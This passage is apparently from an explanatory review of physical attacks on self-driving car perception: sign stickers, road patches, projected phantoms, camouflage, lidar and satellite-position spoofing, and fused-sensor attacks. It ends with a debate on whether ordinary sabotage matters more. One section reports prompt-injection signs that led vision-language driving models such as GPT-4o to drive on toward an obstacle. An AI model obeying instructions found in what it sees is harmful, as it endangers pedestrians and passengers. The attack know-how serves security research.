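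*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied that detectors at the time still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues then reported an improved method that did fool a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which put the pattern on the camera instead of the sign, recounts this dispute and notes that digital attacks often fail in the physical world. These papers do not establish how the sign readers in cars on sale would respond to such attacks.

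A driver would have seen a stop sign with stickers on it and, even after looking closely, would have read the word "stop". The researchers made the stickers resemble graffiti because people are used to seeing graffiti on signs.

### Misleading road markings

Lane markings guide the steering directly, so an error in reading them can move the car within seconds. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) tested a Tesla Model S running Autopilot. The researchers first tried to hide a lane line from the software, and succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that they expected any driver to notice. They suspected that Tesla had trained the software on many broken and partly covered lines, which would help it detect a lane from faint markings.

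Software that can piece a lane together from scraps of paint may also detect a lane where there is none, so the researchers tried the opposite attack. They put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction, and the software joined them into a line that led the car into the oncoming lane. If their explanation is right, training the software to resist attacks that hide lanes had made it easier to fool with false ones.

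A human driver would have seen some marks on the tarmac, and even one who mistook them for paint would have known that they led into oncoming traffic. The researchers thought the software should have used the same knowledge to reject the false lane.

In a reply published by Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to. Makers of driverless cars can't give that answer, and some evidence suggests it is too optimistic even for driver assistance.

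In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried to make a car leave its lane before an attentive driver could react. They set a limit of 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of drivers' reaction time to a hazard. They targeted the lane-centring function of OpenPilot, whose code is public.

Moving a car sideways is harder than getting a sign misread, because the controls limit how fast the steering can turn. Sato and colleagues calculate that fooling the software on a single camera frame would shift a car travelling at 45 miles an hour by at most 0.3 millimetres. The attack therefore has to succeed on frame after frame, and each success turns the car slightly, which changes what the camera sees next. The researchers used a model of the car's motion to predict the camera's view from each new position, and optimised one pattern for the whole predicted path.

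The pattern looked like dirt on a road repair. It left the real lane lines in place, and its stains were always darker than the lines. The researchers added it digitally to 40 recorded drives, trying to push the car left in one test and right in another, which made 80 scenarios. The faintest version succeeded in 78 of them and the two stronger versions in all 80. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average.

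Predicting the car's motion made the attack much more successful. On the shortest stretch of road the researchers tried, their method worked in 66 per cent of cases. A pattern they optimised for varied views of a single frame never worked, and a false lane line worked in 2.5 per cent of cases. So Tencent Keen Security Lab's trick, which used a junction without lane lines, probably doesn't carry over to a well-marked road.

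Sato and colleagues also asked 100 participants whether they would take over the driving at various points on the approach. With the most visible pattern, fewer than a quarter decided to do so before the attack took effect. With the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15 per cent would have taken over 2.5 seconds beforehand, a share similar to that for a clean road repair. A driver would have seen a dirty road with good lane lines and had no reason to act until the car swerved.

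The researchers tested the steps of a real attack separately. In a simulator, the patch steered the car into a barrier or an oncoming lorry in every run. On a printed road at one-twelfth scale, the patch made OpenPilot's own camera device produce a steering command of 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without it. The effect held under 12 lighting conditions. The researchers also drove a Toyota Camry towards cardboard boxes while feeding false lane readings into its software. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking switched on.

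Each step worked, but nobody drove a full-size car over a printed patch. The patches in the main tests were tens of metres long and would be hard to lay on a public road unnoticed. OpenPilot found its lane by camera. A driverless taxi that also follows a detailed map should be harder to mislead, though this experiment can't show how much harder.

### Pictures taken for real objects

Unlike the road patch, the attacks in *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, required very little mathematics. In the paper, a "phantom" is a flat picture, projected or shown on a screen, that a car's software treats as real. The researchers tested phantoms on a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware and on the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that alerts the driver. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, and the Mobileye unit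 reported a speed limit from a projected sign.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, inserted a phantom stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's commercial. They played the commercial on a television on a closed campus road, as a stand-in for a digital billboard. A Model X approached on Autopilot and stopped in the middle of the road.

Sources differ on how briefly a phantom image can appear and still fool the system. The researchers' project page gives an eighth of a second for the Tesla. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, which reprints a Wired report, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye unit.

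The Tesla also had sensors that measure distance, and nothing solid stood where the phantom pedestrian appeared. Nassi thinks that when the sensors disagreed, the software relied on the camera as a precaution. But software that ignored anything only the camera had detected would sometimes ignore a real hazard.

Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at Cruise, objected that the attack would not work on most truly driverless cars because they use lidar, which measures distance and doesn't detect pictures. The researchers had not tested such cars. Miller's objection is strong for the phantom pedestrian, since lidar would detect flat road where a body should be. It is weaker for the stop sign, because a real stop sign is also a picture on a flat surface, and lidar can't read either one. To reject the false sign, the car would need to identify it as part of an advertisement or use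 a map that showed no stop line there.

Most drivers who noticed a stop sign in the corner of a hamburger advertisement would know not to stop for it. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, expects that most drivers would not notice it, and so would have no idea why the car had braked.

Other researchers have varied the method. *MobilBye* (2019) describes an attack that a drone can carry out on a Mobileye unit, and argues that an attacker may not need anything as complicated as an optimised pattern. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes hiding the phantom sign in an advertisement printed for a billboard or the side of a bus, so that the attacker never has to visit the site of the attack. The sign is meant to go unnoticed by both printers and drivers.

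Some projected images would mislead people too. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), researchers projected false lane lines onto a test track and reported that they looked authentic to both human observers and the camera. If so, the attack endangers human drivers as well and does not depend on a weakness specific to machines. The phantom pedestrian is a mixed case, because at night many people would probably brake for it, then see that it was flat and drive on.

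### A car that the cameras miss

Phantoms make a car react to something that isn't there, but failing to detect a solid object is usually more dangerous. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to hide an entire car with camouflage.

Many recent driving systems merge images from cameras around the vehicle into one internal overhead map, called a bird's-eye view (BEV), and detect objects in that map. Earlier camouflage targeted a single camera and works less well against these systems. A small patch on the bodywork is even less effective because it is hidden from many angles.

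Lyu and colleagues simulated the same scenes twice, once with the target car and once without it, and compared the two internal maps:

$$D = \left|B_{\text{car}} - B_{\text{empty}}\right|$$

They then adjusted the pattern on the car's surface to reduce $D$, so that the map with the car in it resembled the map of an empty road. The car affects only about 3 per cent of the map. When the researchers calculated $D$ over the whole map, the pattern had almost no effect, because irrelevant differences elsewhere outweighed those the car caused. The pattern worked once they calculated $D$ only over the area around the car.

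They scored detection by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cars or reports false ones. In simulation, the pattern cut the score from 0.618 to 0.191 on the model used to design it. They also tested the pattern on four related models not used in the design. The score fell from 0.721 to 0.285 on the worst affected model and from 0.514 to 0.381 on the least affected.

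For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern, stuck it onto a full-size Audi and photographed the car from a platform with six cameras. They measured what share of a model's detections of the car in ordinary paint disappeared when the pattern was on it. The share averaged 51 per cent on three models they had not used to design the pattern, about the same as the 50 per cent on the model they had used. For the best earlier camouflage, it was between 29 and 43 per cent.

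This is a successful transfer attack, and it weakens the argument that robotaxis are safe because outsiders can't obtain their models. The argument still has some force, because all the models were research systems that build the same kind of map, and a company's own system may differ from these more than they do from each other.

The 51 per cent may also include cases in which the software found the Audi but put it slightly in the wrong place, because a detection counted as lost if the model's box did not overlap the car's true position by at least half. A moving car would get many chances to detect the Audi, although these would not be independent if the pattern worked best from certain angles. The researchers used recorded images rather than a moving car, and had no lidar to measure the Audi's shape. In simulation, they also recovered much of the lost accuracy by retraining the models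 on camouflaged cars.

Of all the camera attacks, this one shows the widest gap between machine and human perception. A human driver would almost certainly have noticed the Audi ahead, however odd its paint job.

### Signs that act as instructions

In all the cases so far, the software misread the scene. A car could also read the scene correctly and respond as no person would. The artist James Bridle illustrated this in 2017 with *Autonomous Trap 001*, in which two rings of road markings made of white salt surround a car. The outer line is broken and the inner line is solid, so a car that obeys the markings may enter but not leave. A human driver would recognize the salt and drive over it. The artwork did not test any driving system, but researchers have since demonstrated something similar with written words.

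It involves vision-language models like the one that Waymo uses for unusual scenes. Such a model turns pictures and words into the same kind of internal numbers and processes them together:

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

The system converts the camera image and the developer's written instructions into numbers, which a language model uses to produce an answer such as "brake" or "turn left". Words on a piece of cardboard in front of the camera reach the language model as part of the image, and nothing guarantees that it will treat them as scenery rather than as instructions. Slipping instructions into material that a model is only supposed to examine is called prompt injection.

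Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about the road before choosing an action. They assumed an attacker who could query the model and knew its general instructions, but had no access to its internal numbers. The attacker could influence the car only by showing it a sign. A program searched for wording and colours that worked across many pictures, much as Eykholt and colleagues had optimised over many views.

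The researchers ran DriveLM with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL, whose weights are public. They also put a similar system on a small robot car and blocked its path with a second robot. The car should have stopped, but the sign said to go on. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose the action the attacker wanted.

| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
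|---|---|---|---|
| Street pictures not used to design the sign | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Street pictures not used to design the sign | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot car, sign off to one side | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | InternVL | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign off to one side | InternVL | 17% | 42% |

The InternVL results overstate the sign's effect, because that model often chose the wrong action with no sign present. With GPT-4o, the sign caused nearly all of the wrong choices.

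Not every sign worked. In one scene with people on a crossing, GPT-4o correctly stopped despite a sign telling it to go forward, but it followed the sign when the same word appeared in different colours. Signs in Spanish, Chinese and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand what a sign was telling the car to do.

The robot test shows why better perception would not solve the problem. GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of hitting it, but then gave the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. Burbano and colleagues suggest that their signs worked more reliably on GPT-4o than on InternVL in new scenes because GPT-4o reads text better. Newer models read text better still, so they will need some other defense against such signs.

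A human driver would have read the sign just as easily, but would also have seen people walking in front of the car at the crossing and stayed put regardless of the sign. The human advantage here is knowing whose instructions to follow, while in the other attacks it is recognising what is there.

How far this applies to robotaxis is uncertain. GPT-4o and InternVL are general-purpose models not trained specifically for driving, and the researchers didn't test any company's car. If a sign caused Waymo's language model to plan a path into a pedestrian, the car's separate check on each planned path should reject it. But the check might allow a needless detour, since the detour could be safe to drive.

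Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system must judge whether an instruction makes sense given the surroundings. Developers can't make the car ignore writing, because it has to follow temporary signs and road workers' boards. They also can't have it accept orders only from a fixed list of people, since anyone might have good reason to warn it about a flooded road.

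## Attacks on lidar, satellite positioning and combined sensors

The usual reply to the camera attacks is that a driverless car has other sensors. Lidar can't read signs, so this defence applies mainly to attacks involving solid objects, where its strength depends on how hard it is to fool the camera and lidar at once.

Suppose an attacker tries to hide a pedestrian and has a probability of 0.1 of fooling the camera and 0.1 of fooling the lidar. If the two are independent, meaning that success against one doesn't change the odds against the other, then

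$$P(\text{both}) = 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports a pedestrian, the second sensor makes an attack that hides a pedestrian ten times less likely to succeed. But an attacker who wants to stop the car with a false pedestrian then needs to fool only one sensor, and the chance of fooling at least one is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, the chance of success is 0.19 for hiding a pedestrian and 0.01 for faking one. Adding radar and requiring any two of the three sensors to agree makes both attacks unlikely to succeed.

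| The car brakes when an object is reported by | Chance of hiding a real object | Chance that a false object stops the car |
|---|---|---|
| The camera, with no other sensor fitted | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The camera or the lidar | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| The camera and the lidar | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Any two of camera, lidar and radar | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Real fusion software weighs confidence scores instead of counting votes, but it has to make the same trade-off. The value of 0.1 is only an example, and measured success rates against lidar range from almost zero to 100 per cent, depending on the sensor and the attack.

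### How a false return moves a point

A lidar fires each pulse in a known direction. If the echo takes $t$ seconds to arrive, the distance to the surface is

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the pulse travels out and back. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves the measured point by 15 metres. In lidar spoofing, an attacker at the roadside or in another vehicle fires laser light at the sensor so that it times the wrong pulse. This changes how far away a point appears, but not its direction.

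An attacker can make an object appear or disappear by moving points in the lidar data. If the attacker gathers points into the shape of the back of a car, the detection software may report a car. To hide a pedestrian, the attacker scatters the person's points or moves them so close to the sensor that the lidar discards them as unreliable. The laser is infrared, so a human driver would not see the beam or the false car, and would still see the pedestrian.

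### From one lidar to nine

Moving a few lidar points is not enough to deceive the software that interprets them. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried an existing spoofing technique on a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar and passed the results to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. None of their patterns made Apollo detect an obstacle, probably because the false points covered only 8 degrees of the lidar's horizontal view, less than a car just ahead would cover.

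The researchers then used full knowledge of Apollo's detection model to search for arrangements of points that it would report as an obstacle about 5 metres ahead. Optimisation alone succeeded in 30 per cent of cases, because it repeatedly got stuck on arrangements that were better than similar ones but not good enough. Adding wider sampling raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In tests that used Apollo's simulator and recorded driving data rather than a real car, the false obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept another from leaving a red light. A year later, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) described a way to create a false vehicle with about 200 points and no knowledge of the model.

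Both papers relied on the same lidar. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine lidars, three older and six newer. With better equipment, they inserted more than 6,000 false points into the VLP-16's data. That is enough to draw a whole car, so an attacker no longer needs to find a weakness in the detection model.

However, they measured this ability on seven of the lidars, and the VLP-16 was the only one on which they could place a shape of their choosing. The other older model fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at equal distances. The newer ones have features that makers added to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, and these also get in an attacker's way:

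- Timing randomisation varies the gap between pulses, so the attacker can't predict when the next one will leave.
- Pulse fingerprinting gives each measurement a recognisable pattern, such as two pulses a certain time apart, and the lidar rejects echoes without it.

To estimate the effect on detection, the researchers applied the errors they had measured to recorded road scenes. Without timing randomisation, five detection models detected a false car in 80 to 100 per cent of cases. With it, the averages fell to between 16 and 34 per cent. Training data also mattered. One model design still detected the false car every time when trained on the public nuScenes data set, but only 16 per cent of the time when trained on Waymo's public data. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as 10 points, which presumably helps it find distant cars but also makes it easy to fool.

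Fingerprinting at its present strength reduced the success of attacks that add false cars by only 3 per cent, and timing randomisation is the better protection against them. Fingerprinting works better against attacks that hide real cars. It reduced their success by 63 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for timing randomisation.

The hiding attack that still worked on newer lidars floods the sensor with pulses so that each distance it measures is random. The attacker does not need to predict the next pulse. In an outdoor test, flooding hid five real cars from Apollo's detection model for more than 10 seconds. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), the damage is hard to undo because the resulting points are close to random noise and hold almost no trace of the original scene.

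One newer lidar in the nine-lidar study seemed almost immune to every attack. But the researchers had no laser at the wavelength it uses, so the result is little evidence that its design is secure.

### A hidden pedestrian at 60 kilometres an hour

A stationary lidar is easy to attack. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a 2023 attack called PLA-LiDAR hid real objects and created false ones while the attacker's vehicle and the target moved at similar speeds, which keeps the aim nearly constant. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier physical tests and lists none from more than 15 metres away and none on a target approaching faster than 5 kilometres an hour.

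Sato, Suzuki and colleagues went well beyond both limits in tests on a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, at up to 60 kilometres an hour (37 miles an hour), and the attack started from as far as 110 metres away. Detection software processed the lidar data but did not control the car. The researchers tested one lidar with timing randomisation and one with fingerprinting, and adapted the flooding attack for the second using partial knowledge of how that lidar scans. The table gives the share of measurements in which the software missed the pedestrian, with the attack figures taken at 60 kilometres an hour.

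| Distance to pedestrian | Randomised timing, no attack | Randomised timing, attack | Fingerprinting, no attack | Fingerprinting, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The braking distance at this speed is about 20 metres. With randomised timing alone, the pedestrian stayed hidden until the car was almost that close, so a car that depended on this lidar would probably have braked too late for someone standing in its lane. With fingerprinting, the attack still worked completely beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, the attack made no difference, because the software missed the pedestrian half the time even without it. The researchers say their equipment sometimes failed to pick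 up the lidar's signal at these distances. They expect they can fix that, so this resistance may not last.

They also tested the attack on a small vehicle with an older lidar, driven by Autoware, another open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock SUV when there was no attack, but drove into it at about 5 kilometres an hour when attacked. In a separate run at 15 kilometres an hour, a false wall made the vehicle stop and stay stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

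No test run combined road speed, a newer lidar and driving software in control of the car. Autoware was also detecting objects by lidar alone, so there was no camera data to check the false lidar readings against. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sensor fusion is "far from being sufficient as a defense", arguing that driverless cars rely heavily on lidar and that other sensors have weaknesses too. Their tests don't establish this. They do make a good point that a second lidar may add little protection, because lidars interfere with each other where their views overlap, so each area is probably covered by only one. The researchers warned companies before publishing, and they acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have countermeasures they don't know about.

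### Interference and radar

In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that use electromagnetic interference, rather than laser light, to change a lidar's output. Features that check the timing or pattern of laser pulses may not stop such an attack.

Radar would be the third vote in the calculation above. It sends out radio waves of steadily changing frequency. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has changed, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. The object's motion shifts the echo's frequency further, which gives its speed. A false radio signal can imitate these differences, and Khan and colleagues cite several studies that altered radar readings this way. Radar is a useful check because fooling it requires a different kind of signal from fooling a camera or lidar. But it captures less detail than either, so it is less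 useful for correcting them when they misidentify an object.

### False satellite positions

A car also combines sensors to work out where it is. Civilian satellite positioning signals carry no proof of origin, so a receiver may accept a stronger false signal and compute the wrong position. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that counted 9,883 such events outside the laboratory, affecting the systems of 1,311 civilian ships.

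The usual way to combine satellite positions with the motion sensors and the match between lidar data and the map is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the position and of its own uncertainty. In one dimension, each new reading changes the estimate like this:

$$\hat{x} = x + K(z - x), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

Here $x$ is the position the filter predicts from its last estimate and the car's motion, $z$ is the new reading, and $\hat{x}$ is the updated estimate. $P$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and $R$ is the uncertainty of the reading. If $P$ is 1 and $R$ is 9, then $K$ is 0.1, and a false reading 50 centimetres to the right moves the estimate by 5 centimetres. If $P$ rises to 9, the same reading moves the estimate by 25 centimetres.

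The filter also rejects outliers. A common rule is to discard a reading when

$$\frac{(z-x)^2}{P+R} > 3.84$$

which means that it lies about two standard deviations or more from the prediction. A sudden large jump therefore achieves nothing, and the lidar match soon corrects a small one.

Shen, Won and colleagues tested how far false satellite readings could shift the position estimated by Baidu's software, which used five lidar positions for every satellite position. They tried a wide range of false values to find the largest error over 10 seconds. With noise-free artificial sensor data, the estimate never moved more than 8 centimetres. On a four-minute recording of a real drive, the error stayed below the roughly 90 centimetres needed to take a car off a local road in 76 per cent of the 10-second periods. This is good evidence that combining the sensors usually reduces the error.

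In 14 per cent of the periods, though, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. The filter's estimate and the lidar match were both unusually uncertain at the time, so $K$ was large for the satellite readings and the lidar corrected less. Each false reading pulled the estimate further from the true position. Eventually the correct lidar position lay so far from the estimate that the outlier check, which normally protects the car, discarded the only source that could have corrected the error. The researchers call this the take-over effect.

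If the position estimate has drifted to the right, the control software steers left to return to what it computes as the middle of the lane, and the car leaves its lane.

An attacker can't choose when the filter is uncertain, so one attack waits for such a moment and then increases the error. On six recorded drives, using the best attack settings for each recording, it pushed the position far enough within two minutes to leave the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts and to enter the oncoming lane in at least 91 per cent. Settings worked out in advance succeeded in 84 and 81 per cent of attempts, respectively.

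These results come from real driving data and real positioning software, but no car moved in response to the attack. The attacker would have to follow the target and track its position closely. The study assumes the car uses its cameras only to find obstacles. A car that checks its position against visible lane lines would have another way to notice the drift. Baidu's software was the only accurate system in the study, but 14 of 18 recent research papers on the subject used the same family of filter, so the weakness may well extend to other makers' systems.

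The protection also depends on a correct lidar match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports using false laser returns to mislead a real robot about its position during a long journey. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, extended this kind of attack to city streets and other places with many landmarks, where it had often failed. They also found that comparing the lidar position with the motion sensors exposed the attack and limited the drift, which supports combining sensors.

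*MirrorDrift* (2026) describes a simpler method, in which a moving mirror reflects the lidar's pulses and makes it record points where there is no object. In a real-world test, the attack shifted the computed position by up to 6 metres on a recent lidar that resists false signals. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting do not prevent this attack, because the reflected pulses are the lidar's own.

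### One object that deceives two sensors

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 is valid only if the two failures have no common cause. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{camera}) \times P(\text{lidar} \mid \text{camera})$$

where the last term is the chance of fooling the lidar in those cases where the camera is already fooled. If that chance is 0.9 instead of 0.1, the result is 0.09, and the second sensor has added almost nothing.

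Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a single object that both sensors would miss. Stickers don't affect lidar because they leave an object's shape unchanged. Changing the shape affects both sensors, because it alters where the laser pulses land and how light and shadow fall in the camera image. The researchers started with ordinary objects such as a traffic cone and adjusted the surface by computer until the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware no longer detected them, although a human driver would still see a slightly worn cone and steer round it.

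Their evidence comes from several kinds of test:

- When they added the objects digitally to 100 recorded street scenes for each of three object types, the fusion software missed them more than 90 per cent of the time.
- A real lidar on a vehicle failed to detect a 3D-printed version in 107 of 108 frames.
- In a miniature scene with a real camera and lidar, the object escaped both at 85 to 90 per cent of 20 positions.
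- In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

The researchers had full knowledge of the software they attacked, but objects designed for one fusion program also worked against others about 75 per cent of the time. They did not drive a full-size driverless car at the cone. The attack did not target radar, so an emergency brake that uses radar might still have stopped the car. Khan and colleagues report a later attack by Zhu and colleagues that used objects to interfere with camera, lidar and radar together, so adding a third sensor doesn't guarantee that the sensors will fail independently.

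An attacker could also coordinate a separate attack on each sensor. Khan and colleagues simulated this by combining infrared light aimed at the camera with false lidar returns, and produced an object that the fusion system detected with high confidence. The attack has so far been shown only in simulation, and coordinating two beams on a moving target would be harder than placing one cone on the ground.

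### When the camera is right and fusion is still wrong

An attacker may not need to fool the camera. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 review, traces how an object hidden from lidar could lead to a collision. One condition it lists is that lidar dominates sensor fusion. If the software follows the lidar whenever the sensors disagree, the attack is as likely to succeed as the attempt to fool the lidar, a probability of 0.1 in the example, however good the camera is.

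Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) found a less obvious version, the frustum attack, which Khan and colleagues describe as keeping the camera and lidar consistent with each other. A frustum is the widening wedge of space that a box in a camera image covers. When the camera detects a car 40 metres ahead, it gives a good direction but only a rough distance. An attacker can add false lidar points closer to the camera but inside the same wedge, so that they fall within the same box in the image. A fusion rule that pairs detections by overlap can then match the real car in the image with the false points and place the car at the wrong distance.

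Comparing apparent sizes should expose a large error in distance, since a car at 10 metres fills much more of the image than one at 40. The attack also requires placing points in a chosen pattern, which Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues managed only on the VLP-16. On that lidar, they found that the attacker's aiming errors were smaller than Hallyburton and colleagues had assumed in 2022, so the false points would fool detection software more often.

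## The view that ordinary sabotage matters more than crafted deception

The attacks on cameras and lidar described so far take expertise, special equipment or both. A person who wants cars to run a stop sign has easier options. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) used this observation to criticise their own field. They accepted that models make strange mistakes, but objected that researchers had written more than fifty papers on defences against tiny image changes, often citing security as the reason, while hardly any of the papers discussed who would carry out such an attack.

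Their argument about stop signs can be set out like this:

1. An attacker picks the easiest method that achieves the goal.
2. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and a fallen sign stays down in any light and from any angle.
3. A crafted sticker takes effort and expertise, and may not work on the car's own model.
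4. The attacker does not need the change to be subtle, as long as the car fails to stop.
5. An attacker will therefore choose ordinary sabotage, and training models to resist subtle changes will do little to make junctions safer.

The claim is that an attacker would choose easier methods, even though the stickers can work. Those methods also work against human drivers.

Gilmer and colleagues add that driverless cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs over and some junctions lack signs they should have. If a car can drive safely through a junction with a missing sign, an attacker gains little by hiding the sign from its cameras. This argument applies less to stickers that make software read a stop sign as a speed limit, because a car might handle false information worse than no information.

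Maps complicate the comparison. A driverless taxi with the stop line on its map may stop even if the sign is no longer standing, while a human driver who doesn't know the area goes straight through. The map could also lead the taxi to stop when a sticker makes it misread the sign.

Defences can also make a model worse at its ordinary job. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which a defended model did better under attack but worse on normal pictures. If attackers alter a share $a$ of the pictures, a model's overall accuracy is

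$$(1-a)\,A_{\text{normal}} + a\,A_{\text{attacked}}$$

and the defended model came out ahead only if $a$ was at least 7.1 per cent. On the road, that would mean that somebody had tampered with one stop sign in 14. The figure comes from one type of attack on general image classifiers and counts every mistake equally, so it only illustrates the trade-off.

The same reasoning applies to other supposed uses of adversarial examples. A driver who wants to beat a traffic camera could design a number plate that confuses the software, but something that looks like mud would defeat both the software and the person who reviews the photograph. Email spammers, however, do craft messages and images to get past filters, because they have a commercial reason to keep trying.

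Records of real attacks give the sceptics some support. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which reports on an expert workshop, looked at 15 case studies of attacks on AI collected by MITRE, a US research organisation. As of September 2022, only one resembled a hostile, real-world attack of the kind that researchers in the field study. It involved corrupting a chatbot's training data. The report warns that the list is probably a severe undercount, since companies have reasons not to disclose attacks and many security teams lack the expertise to recognise them.

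### A fallen sign in Florida

Missing signs were a danger long before driverless cars. On the night of 7 February 1996, three 18-year-old men drove into a rural junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, where the stop sign was lying on the ground. A lorry hit their car and killed them. Police charged three young people who admitted stealing about 20 other signs nearby but denied touching this one. A jury convicted them of manslaughter in 1997, and the judge sentenced each of them to 30 years in prison, suspended after 15. The Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997) reported that this was believed to be the first US case in which vandalism of a traffic sign had led to a multiple manslaughter conviction.

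In *Miller v. State* (2001), the Florida District Court of Appeal overturned the manslaughter convictions because of the prosecutor's closing argument. The case depended on a friend of the defendants, who had said only that he believed they had told him the thefts took place the day before. The prosecutor told the jury that the friend was "relatively certain". She also treated a police officer's remarks on body language as expert evidence and invited jurors to judge one defendant's honesty by his eye movements. One of the three judges thought the evidence was too weak for the manslaughter charges to have gone to the jury.

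Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges in May 2001, according to the National Registry of Exonerations, and the three did community service for the thefts. By then, several witnesses had testified that the sign was down days before the crash. Another witness had seen a lorry reversing towards it the day before, and found it on the ground when he came back. Nobody has established that vandals took the sign down, so the case is weaker evidence about sabotage than the original verdict suggested. But it shows that a missing sign can be deadly when a human is driving.

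The case also shows that an obvious hazard can stay in place. At least 11 trial witnesses had noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash but had not reported it. As a defence lawyer pointed out, other drivers had passed through the junction unharmed, since a missing sign causes a collision only if other traffic arrives at the wrong moment.

Other ways of endangering drivers are just as simple, such as dropping a heavy object from a bridge or pointing a laser at a driver's eyes. A falling object threatens passengers in a robotaxi as much as those in any other car. A driverless car has no driver for a laser to dazzle, but the laser might still affect a camera.

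### Why people rarely do it

If these acts are so easy, something other than difficulty must keep most people from trying to cause crashes. Economists often model a crime as worthwhile to the offender when

$$qB > c + pS$$

where $q$ is the chance that it works, $B$ is what the offender gains, $c$ is the effort, $p$ is the chance of being caught and punished, and $S$ is the severity of the punishment. Most people do not want to hurt strangers, so for them $B$ is zero or negative and the act would not be worthwhile even if it were effortless and safe.

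Sign theft is consistent with this view, because it is common where people want the sign or the thrill. A county engineer estimated that a quarter of the road signs ever put up around Tampa were eventually vandalised, knocked down or stolen. One of the Florida defendants told a reporter that they took signs "for a rush". According to a defence lawyer, half the potential jurors said they had taken a road sign, and three of them served on the six-member jury. By contrast, someone who takes down a sign to kill can't choose the victim and usually has nothing to gain.

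The risk of being caught is harder to judge. The Florida investigators found their suspects through local rumours, but they had no fingerprints from the sign and no eyewitness, and the manslaughter case eventually collapsed.

People disagreed about the punishment even at the time. The prosecutor hoped that long sentences would deter others, and said that publicity about the case had already stopped some young people elsewhere in Florida from taking a stop sign that was on their scavenger-hunt list. A public defender replied that local teenagers would know nothing about the sentences the next day. Neither offered more than anecdotes. Lack of motive seems to be the best explanation for why deliberate attacks are rare, but one case and common sense are weak evidence for it.

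Driverless cars could change the motives for sabotage. A person who would never risk killing a stranger might stall an empty car owned by a company they dislike. People have already interfered with robotaxis.

### Whether deceiving a machine is a crime

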